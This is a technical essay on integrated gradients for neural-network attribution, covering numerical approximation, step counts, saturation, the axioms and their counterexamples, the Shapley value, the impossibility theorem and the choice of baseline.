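The two attributions add up to 3, the value of f, though a different path from the baseline could divide the 3 differently. Gradient times input would give each feature twice as much. For any function covered by Euler's theorem, gradient times input adds up to k times f, and integrated gradients corrects this by dividing each attribution by k. The division arises because the function's derivatives along a line from zero are proportional to αᵏ⁻¹, which averages 1/k as α goes from 0 to 1. For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so the two methods agree and one backward pass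 gives the exact integral. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this by removing the biases from standard networks.

The preprint applies integrated gradients to a language model that predicted "than" with a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The baseline replaced each word with a vector of zeros. Integrated gradients assigned −0.18 to "the", −0.14 to "shareholders", 0.19 to "claimed" and 0.66 to "more", which add up to 0.5322. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009.

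### The algorithm and its error

The integral can't be solved by hand for a large network, so in practice people approximate it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Choose the output F, the baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the intermediate input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each intermediate input to get its gradient.
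4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

This sum takes the gradient at the right-hand end of each step, which produces an error wherever the gradient is changing. For x₁x₂ with 20 steps, the values of α are 0.05, 0.10, ..., 1, and their average is 0.525 instead of 0.5. Each feature then gets 1.575 and the total is 3.15, which is 5% too high. In this example the relative excess with m steps is 1/m, so 100 steps would reduce it to 1%.

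Taking the gradient in the middle of each step removes the error here, because the gradient grows linearly and its middle value equals its average over the step. Even a single step is enough, since the gradient at the halfway point (0.5, 1.5) is (1.5, 0.5), and multiplying by the distances 1 and 3 gives 1.5 for each input.

Software has moved away from the right-hand rule. According to the *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, Facebook's attribution library, the default is 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly. DEEL-AI's library uses the trapezoidal rule, according to its own *Integrated Gradients* documentation. Two people who report using 50 steps may therefore have computed slightly different attributions.

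Gauss–Legendre quadrature with m points is exact for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1, but the gradient of a ReLU network is not a polynomial, because it stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off and then jumps. Finding every jump makes it possible to compute the integral exactly, but Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, put the number of gradients required at about 14,000 per image for large models.

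*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead. Its network for graph data uses the nonlinear function z + θz², with a learned θ. The score is then a polynomial whose degree at most doubles with each block of layers, so a network with three blocks needs only four gradients for an exact result. The method can't be used to explain an ordinary network that already exists.

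### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

The lower end of the first range now looks optimistic. Swain and Singhi measured the gap on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the network InceptionV3, both for evenly spaced steps and for steps whose positions they had optimised on 200 images:

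| Steps | Gap, even spacing | Gap, optimised spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The gradients change fastest at about α = 0.1, where the darkened picture first becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Sixteen evenly spaced steps put only one or two points below that value. Swain and Singhi report savings of up to fourfold, but for a variant of the method that blurs the picture. For plain integrated gradients, 16 well-placed points are only about as good as 32 evenly spaced ones, and by 128 steps there is no advantage.

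Other networks need different numbers of steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* used 128 steps for AlexNet, an older image network, after comparing the attributions with those from 300 steps. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. About 500 steps were enough for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, while Qwen needed 1,000.

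The number of steps needed also depends on what the attributions are for. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared how similar attributions to a language model's internal units were, and needed only an average difference. That difference was between 0.06 and 0.10 with one to three steps and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven, so seven steps sufficed. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output among 16,384 routes through an image network. The total was accurate to within 1% even with the fewest steps tried, but the study used 64. With 64 steps, the list of the largest contributions overlapped by more than 90% with the list from 512 steps for the vast majority of images.

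Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, so 300 steps take as much computation as 300 input gradients. On language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that integrated gradients took about 20 times as much computation as a method that uses a single gradient, and performed worse. Integrated gradients gave too much weight to the earliest words because gradients were large near the all-zero baseline, where the inputs don't resemble real text.

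### What a matching total leaves open

A large gap in step 6 proves that the attributions are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the gap is small. For example, let f = x₁² − x₂², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The correct attributions are 1 and −1. With a single right-hand step, the algorithm returns 2 and −2. Both are double the correct values, but they still add up to 0, as completeness requires. Swain and Singhi therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error.

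A stable ranking can also be falsely reassuring, because the attributions themselves may still change. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attributed a language-model classifier's uncertainty about its answer to the words of the question, using a variant of integrated gradients that samples baselines and points at random. On four test cases, changing the number of samples left the order of the words almost the same, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the attributions differed by a median of 16%.

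They also found a case where the total matched but the attributions explained the wrong change. Adding a test result to a medical question lowered the classifier's uncertainty measure by 0.479. To compare the two versions word by word, they had to pad and realign the shorter one, which altered the baseline so much that the decrease became an increase of 0.003. The attributions added up to that increase almost perfectly. Running the baseline in its original form reveals such a problem and takes one extra forward pass.

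### The flat part of the path

The flat part of the path, where the score barely changes, matters a great deal in integrated gradients, even though the usual argument for the method is that it captures the part where the score rises, which the input gradient misses. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) relies on the same idea to save time, using more steps where the class probability changes quickly and fewer where it is flat.

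Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the score had completed 90% of its rise. Over 2,500 photographs, the score reached this point on average 28% of the way along the path in one network, 38% in another and 49% in a third. By definition, the rest of the path accounts for only a tenth of the score's total rise, but its attributions were on average 1.8 to 2.5 times as large in absolute value as those from the first part.

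The formula for g′(α) in the completeness proof shows how this can happen. When the score is flat, the terms of the sum cancel, but individual terms can still be nonzero, as with +5 and −5. These terms accumulate over a long flat stretch, and in these networks they mostly looked like noise. Attributions from the rising part alone were better at identifying pixels whose removal changed the score, and they varied less when Miglani and colleagues added small disturbances to the image. They advise plotting the score and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the map, which takes almost no extra computation because the algorithm has to evaluate the network at those points anyway.

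### The original applications

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. They illustrated it with selected examples and did not measure how often the attributions were right.

The preprint included two small tests. On average over 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the highest attributions lowered the score more than blacking out those with the largest gradients. In 82 of 100 other images, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the object than the gradient did. Sundararajan and colleagues did not fully trust either test, because blacked-out images are unlike the training data and an object's surroundings may be valid evidence for a network's prediction. They admitted relying heavily on "eyeballing", which they called subjective and prone to cherry-picking.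 In the 2017 paper they argued from axioms instead.

One of the image networks grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the example shown, the attributions fall on a few spots that appear to be lesions, with negative values inside each spot and positive values around its edge. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. That may be right, but the network could also be recognising the lesion as a whole. With a black baseline, a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel would lower the severity score, on average along the path. Brightening a dark lesion makes it fade, so we would expect negative attributions inside it even if the network recognises the whole lesion.

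The first text network sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Its attributions mostly agreed with familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer, and suggested a new one, "total number". They also showed the word "charles" triggering a yes/no answer in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley played more minutes than another player. A name should have no such effect, so this looks like an accident of the training data. The paper doesn't report swapping in another name, which would have been an easy way to confirm it. For the translation model, the attributions paired words sensibly, linking the German "und" to "and" and "morgen" to "morning".

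The chemistry application is the most convincing, because the attributions led researchers to a fault that they could confirm independently. The networks predict whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. A few chemists who looked at the attributions for 100 active molecules immediately recognised familiar structures such as aromatic rings.

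In a second version of the network, however, five carbon atoms in the same molecule all received an attribution of exactly 0.0043, although one had an oxygen atom as a neighbour and another did not. This version had only one convolution layer, which was too few to combine information about an atom with information about its neighbours, so all atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond had identical effects on the output. The network still predicted well, perhaps because an atom's neighbours can mostly be inferred from its element and bonds. If so, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, a much simpler model that treats a molecule as a bag of atoms might do equally well.

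## The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that tested the attribution method alone. A poor result could also come from the network or from the images altered for the experiment. An axiom is a property that every attribution method should have, and a proof or a counterexample can settle whether a given method has it.

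The 2017 paper uses six axioms. F is the output, x the input and x′ the baseline.

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. For F = x², a change from 0 to 3 must earn x something.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: a feature that F does not depend on gets zero. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², x₂ always gets 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. It must not matter whether a network computes 2x or x + x.
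- Linearity: the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G. If F gets (1, 2) and G gets (3, 0), then 2F + G gets (5, 4).
- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, they add up to 0.8.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. For x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ must get the same.

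The name of sensitivity (a) is unfortunate, because the input gradient measures sensitivity exactly and still violates it under saturation.

Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is true of integrated gradients only because the method gives zero to a feature that does not change, so if only one feature changes, it gets credit for the whole change in output. A method that always credits the entire change to x₂ is also complete, but it violates sensitivity (a) because it gives x₁ nothing even when only x₁ has changed.

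People also misread implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, cites the axiom as a reason to expect similar attribution maps from networks trained with different random seeds, but it found an average correlation of only 0.52 between their maps. Networks that are about equally accurate can still compute different functions, so a method could satisfy the axiom and still produce this result. The low correlation is still a problem for anyone hoping to discover medical facts from such maps.

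### Finite differences in LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are older alternatives to integrated gradients that also work backwards from the score. In LRP, each unit receives a share of the score and divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's weighted sum. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a baseline, then replaces the derivative of each nonlinear unit with a finite difference, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. LRP in effect does the same with zero as every unit's reference value.

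A large step avoids the saturation problem. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 0.5, while the ReLU's derivative at x = 2 is 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio and correctly gives x an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The price is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

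- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, because ReLU(x₁) − 1 differs from ReLU(x₁ − 1) only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks output 0. Their output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

Integrated gradients follows the line (3α, α). The output stays at 0 until α = 0.5, after which the gradient is (1, −1). The average gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂ in both networks.

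DeepLIFT gives the same answer for f. The input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 0.5, which halves the contributions of 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. In g, the input and output of the outer ReLU both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The input of the inner ReLU for x₁ rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. So x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ gets −1.

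LRP produces the same two attributions if biases take no share of the score. The outer unit of f receives 3 and −1 from the features and divides its score of 1 in that ratio, into 1.5 and −0.5. The outer unit of g receives 2 and −1 and passes them down unchanged. If biases do take a share, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks, the same as gradient times input. Whether LRP breaks the axiom therefore depends on the variant.

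Sundararajan and colleagues say the problem arises because the chain rule fails for finite differences. The formula they give to show this is actually an identity, because in a chain of single units the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a unit adds several inputs. Both networks subtract 1. In f, the outer unit does this, and the resulting ratio shrinks the contributions of both features. In g, the unit that belongs to x₁ does it, so only x₁'s contribution shrinks. Derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the same total however one divides a function into units.

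The same example shows that guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet violate sensitivity (a). The output of f falls from 2 at (3, 0) to 1 at (3, 1), so x₂ matters. But the backward signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, so both methods discard it and assign x₂ zero attribution.

How much this counts against LRP and DeepLIFT depends on what one wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a large network can represent one function with many different weights, so the explanation would depend on accidents of training. That is a fair worry for someone who wants to understand the function, but someone who wants to know how this particular network arrives at its output might reasonably expect f and g to get different explanations.

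### Which methods satisfy which axioms

The table below is for signed attributions, and it treats SmoothGrad as the exact average over all possible noise.

| Axiom | Input gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
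| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Completeness | No | In special cases | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The function F = 2x − x² explains most of the first row. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is zero. Adding noise does not help, because the gradient at 1 + ε is −2ε, which averages to zero when the noise is symmetric. Sarpong and Commey say the raw gradient satisfies sensitivity (a), but this example contradicts them.

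The first four methods all satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance and linearity because derivatives do. A feature that never affects the output has a derivative of zero everywhere, and a derivative depends only on the function. The methods also satisfy symmetry, because two swappable features with equal values have equal derivatives. Taking absolute values for display breaks linearity, because F and −F then have the same map even though the two functions add up to zero. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input is complete for linear models and for ReLU networks without biases.

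Grad-CAM fails every row because it works on a hidden layer and averages gradients there. Two networks can compute the same function with different feature maps, and a hidden layer can respond differently to two pixels even when swapping them never changes the output. If the score depends only on the left half of a feature map, averaging the gradient over the whole map still gives credit to the right half wherever it is active. The average gradients can also all be zero when the score is flat. Finally, Grad-CAM sets negative values in the finished map to zero, which breaks linearity.

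The input gradient already satisfies four of the six axioms. Integrated gradients adds sensitivity (a) and completeness, the two that involve a change in output from the baseline.

### The 2017 uniqueness argument

Sundararajan and colleagues went further and argued that integrated gradients is essentially the only method of its kind that the axioms allow. Their argument starts from a larger family, the path methods. Instead of a straight line, take any path γ(t) from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, and let

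Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates geometrically how the choice of path affects attributions. For F = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square and that of x₂ is the area above it, so the two always add up to 1. The straight line gives each input 0.5, while a path that first raises x₁ and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

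The 2017 paper claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. It cites a 2004 theorem on cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman rather than giving its own proof. In cost sharing, F is the cost of a project, each xᵢ is what one participant demands, and the attribution is that participant's bill. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described in 1974, so it seemed natural to apply the theorem to attribution.

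The other half of the argument is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If x₁ is greater than x₂ along part of a path, one can build a function that is symmetric in the two features but changes only along that part, and the two features will receive different attributions.

### The counterexamples

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem doesn't transfer to neural networks. A cost never falls when someone demands more, so the theorem covers only functions that never decrease and cost shares that are zero or positive. A network's score can fall when an input increases, and negative attributions are then unavoidable.

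This allows paths that overshoot the input and come back. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1), one such path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then back to (0.5, 1). On the first segment x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets no attribution. On the last segment x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets −0.5. The total attributions are −0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which add up to 0.5 as they should. The method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x₁ a negative attribution in a function that never falls when x₁ rises, which no average over one-directional paths can do. The claim in the 2017 paper must be about one-directional paths, since Friedman's theorem covers no others, so this example shows that the claim is false. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of any kind.

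Attributing a score to hidden units already involves overshooting paths, because a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall several times as the input moves along a straight line.

Lerma and Lucas attacked the other half. The symmetry axiom only applies when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In all other cases it demands nothing, and the path may bend. They give a formula for paths that are straight when the axiom applies and curved otherwise. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), their path gives x₁x₂ the attributions 0.229 and 0.271, where the straight line gives 0.25 each. (They say that their paths never turn back, which is wrong for some inputs, such as (1, 3), but right for this one.)

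They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines unless another path can be justified. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that adapts to the network in order to reduce noise, and argues that this path preserves symmetry too.

### The repaired theorems

Each repair adds axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues proposed non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This rules out the overshooting path above. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages of one-directional path methods, which is roughly what the 2017 paper had claimed.

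To get from there to the straight-line path, Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn proved four theorems in a 2023 preprint, published in final form in 2025. Each theorem singles out integrated gradients in a different way.

- Among one-directional path methods, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance. This axiom requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions alone, provided that the model and the baseline are converted too.
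- Among all baseline methods, it is the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality concerns models that depend only on the sum of the features. With a zero baseline, the attributions must then be proportional to the features' values.
- It is also the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity. Under this last axiom, if F never responds more strongly to one feature than G does to another, the attribution per unit of change must not be larger in F either. For ReLU networks the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity, or a version of the monotonicity axiom that does without derivatives.
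- For functions that equal their Taylor series, it is the only method that divides a product of powers according to the exponents and whose attributions for the Taylor approximations converge to those for the function itself.

Affine scale invariance requires the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input. Shifting and rescaling the features can turn any baseline into (0, 0, ...) and any input into (1, 1, ...), so the path for every pair must be a stretched copy of the path between those two points. All features have the same value as each other at each of those points, so symmetry applies and the path between them must be straight. The curved paths of Lerma and Lucas violate affine scale invariance because their shape depends on the values of the baseline and input.

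The theorems are correct, but they depend on the extra axioms, some of which are hard to find compelling for a neural network. Proportionality makes sense when investors pool their money and the return depends on the total, but it is less clear why it should apply to pixels, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit. They also doubt that there is a single best method, since no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. A sensible way to use their results is to ask whether the extra axioms suit the problem.

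### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The main alternative that satisfies all six axioms is the Shapley value. It changes the features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much the output changes with each feature, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders. Each order traces a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average over many paths.

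Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line (α, 3α), x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients attributes the full change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the variables can change from their baseline values to their input values. In either order, F stays at 0 until the second variable changes, and that variable gets the full credit, so each receives one half on average.

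Preferring one result over the other is, as they say, "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients identifies x₁ as the bottleneck, because a small increase in x₁ would raise the output but a small increase in x₂ would not. The Shapley value reflects that setting either feature to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Integrated gradients is awkwardly sensitive to small input changes here. It gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value barely changes. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or max functions, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionate change in integrated gradients. They also bound the effect when the gradient changes smoothly.

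Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also differ on products. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value splits the output evenly between x₁ and x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the even split naive.

The Shapley value takes too much computation to be practical for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and even one order requires running the network 10,000 times. The Shapley value also depends on the network's output for images that take some pixels from the input and the rest from the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

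The axioms sometimes force an unhelpful result. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) discusses a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. With both on, the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. Completeness makes the attributions add up to 0 and symmetry makes them equal, so both must be 0, the same as when both features are off. Any method that satisfies these two axioms, including the Shapley value, gives this answer.

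Janizek and colleagues fix it by applying integrated gradients to its own attributions, which gives a number for every pair of features. If the network computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, each feature on its own gets 0.5 at (1, 1), and the interaction between them gets −0.5 twice, once in each direction. The total is still 0, but a reader can now see that the two features cancel each other out.

### The impossibility theorem

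In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (PNAS, 2024; preprint 2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity, which are supposed to make attributions trustworthy, also limit what anyone can learn from them. The theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. It holds for any sufficiently rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

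Completeness and linearity have specific meanings in this theorem. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over a distribution of baselines, which may be a single baseline. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The ordinary linearity axiom would be too weak for the theorem. For example, a method for two features could give x₂ the derivative of F with respect to x₁, and give x₁ the rest of F(x) − F(x′). This method would be complete and satisfy the ordinary axiom, but anyone could read that derivative directly from the attribution to x₂.

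Suppose someone sees the attributions for one input and must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near that input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Any rule for choosing has a worst-case probability of being right over all the models in the class for which the first hypothesis is true, and another over all those for which the second is true. According to the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin without looking at the attributions gives a sum of exactly 1.

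It covers practical questions, such as what a rejected loan applicant could change to be accepted (algorithmic recourse), or whether a model responds at all to a watermark in a particular photograph (a check for spurious features).

Three functions of a single feature are enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1.

- F = x
- F = 2x up to x = 0.75, and 3 − 2x after that
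- F = 2x up to x = 0.5, and 1 after that

All three functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces each attribution to be 1, but their slopes at the input are 1, −2 and 0. For all three, a rule based only on the attribution must therefore have the same probability p of predicting that raising x raises the output. The rule is right with probability p for F = x and 1 − p for the function with slope −2 there, and these probabilities add up to 1.

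With more features, functions like these can be added together, one per feature, and linearity ensures that no feature's attribution changes. With a distribution of baselines, the functions must also have the right average, which requires extra bends located away from the input. The class of models must therefore contain functions with enough straight pieces. A linear model has no bends, and dividing its attribution for feature i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the slope exactly.

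The plain gradient distinguishes the three functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can succeed on questions about small changes where integrated gradients fails. Their theorem therefore makes rigorous the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the total change in output from the baseline to the input, and that total may reveal nothing about the slope at the input.

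Summaries of the theorem often miss this. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In fact integrated gradients satisfies the theorem's requirements, and that is the reason it falls under the theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) puts it as the unsurprising fact that a linear model cannot capture a highly non-linear one. But none of the functions above has more than two straight pieces, and the gradient, which also provides just one number per feature, tells them apart. (*Sum-of-Parts* has an impossibility result of its own, in which attribution to single features fails for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It recommends attributing to groups instead.)

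The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show how often integrated gradients misleads people about trained networks. The sign of an attribution would usually be a good guide to the slope if scores rose steadily from the baseline to the input, but in the networks that Miglani and colleagues measured, the score mostly levelled off long before the path reached the input. The theorem also does not concern the question that integrated gradients was designed to answer, which is how to divide the change from a chosen baseline.

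Bilodeau and colleagues give practical advice, although *Sum-of-Parts* complains that their work offers no clear suggestions. They recommend stating the question concretely and answering it by running the model repeatedly, and they show that this simple approach can beat more complicated attribution methods. For the loan applicant, this means changing the income within a realistic range and watching the decision. If at least a tenth of the possible changes lower the score, 44 random trials have a 99% chance of finding a drop.

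## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients divides the change in output between a baseline and the input among the features, so the attributions depend on the baseline. In the earlier example, f = x₁x₂ at (1, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 1.5. With a baseline of (0, 3), x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 0, because only x₁ changes and the derivative with respect to it is 3 along the whole path. With (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 3. The output is 0 at all three baselines, so the attributions add up to 3 each time and completeness can't be used to choose among the baselines.

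*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, because the reading equals the baseline.

Some fields have an obvious baseline. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) explains a network that infers physical activity from heart recordings. No heart produces a recording of zeros, and cardiologists compare recordings with the resting heartbeat, so the baseline is a recording made at rest. Getnet and colleagues shift it by up to one heartbeat until it best matches the recording they want to explain. Without this step, a peak in one recording could line up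 with a trough in the other, and the attributions would partly reflect when each recording started.

### Black, blurred and noisy images

Photographs have no agreed baseline. Black is the usual choice, but the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 for a black pixel, so black pixels get no attribution. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, the map for a killer whale leaves out its black parts. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels, as does the mean of the ImageNet photographs, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a uniform grey image, for grey ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) criticised a comparison of attribution maps for including such pixels, because their zero attributions come from the baseline and not from the network.

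In one sense the zeros are correct, because the baseline stands for absence and an absent feature should get nothing. But black in a photograph of a killer whale isn't absence. Sturmfels and colleagues consider four alternatives:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the value furthest from its actual one. Every pixel can then get credit, but the baseline looks like a kind of negative, which still contains a lot of information about the photograph.
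- A blurred copy removes detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so edges and textures tend to get more of the credit.
- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value. Some values land close to the actual ones by chance, and those pixels get almost nothing.
- Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has the same defect.

They tested these baselines, and one that uses training images, on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how far the score fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the pixels were removed by blurring, which suggests that a baseline scores well partly because it resembles the method of removal. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and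 only slightly better than random. They don't say which baseline is best overall.

Judging the maps by eye is no more reliable. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the class. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a convincing outline of the digit, while the gradient attributions highlighted the corner, which the network relied on.

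Another approach is to choose a neutral baseline using the network's own output. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that a black image looks uninformative to people but may be informative to a model, such as one that separates black images from white ones. Tan's baseline is the input for which the model's class probabilities are as even as possible. On small artificial tables where the relevant columns were known, the baselines that gave the most accurate attributions were close to this one. The evidence on handwritten digits is weaker because Tan had to treat a vote among other attribution methods as the correct answer.

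### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is right, one can average over many. Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which draws baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where E is the average over random baselines x′ from D and random positions α between 0 and 1. Each sample needs one baseline, one position and one gradient, so there is no need to compute a full integral for every baseline. If (0, 0) and (0, 3) are equally likely baselines for x₁x₂ at (1, 3), the attributions are the averages of 1.5 and 3 for x₁ and of 1.5 and 0 for x₂, or 2.25 and 0.75.

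The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. A black pixel now gets credit whenever the sampled image has a different colour there and the network responds to the difference. But the total converges more slowly. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it was further from its correct value after 500 samples than after 500 steps from one baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method also often overrates irrelevant background.

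Expected gradients also changes the question to why an input's score differs from that of a typical training example. For a loan decision, that may be exactly what someone wants to know. It is less obviously the right question for a photograph of a whale, where the typical training image might be a dog.

### The constant-shift test

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, also tests other attribution methods on the two equivalent digit networks that exposed a flaw in gradient times input. One network takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. They differ only in the biases of the first layer. A unit there computes w·x + b, so if the input changes to x + m, a new bias of b − w·m keeps the unit's value the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give both networks the same attributions, a requirement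 they call input invariance.

| Method | Maps for the two networks |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Same |
| Gradient times input | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Same |
| SmoothGrad on the input gradient | Same |
| SmoothGrad on gradient times input | Different |

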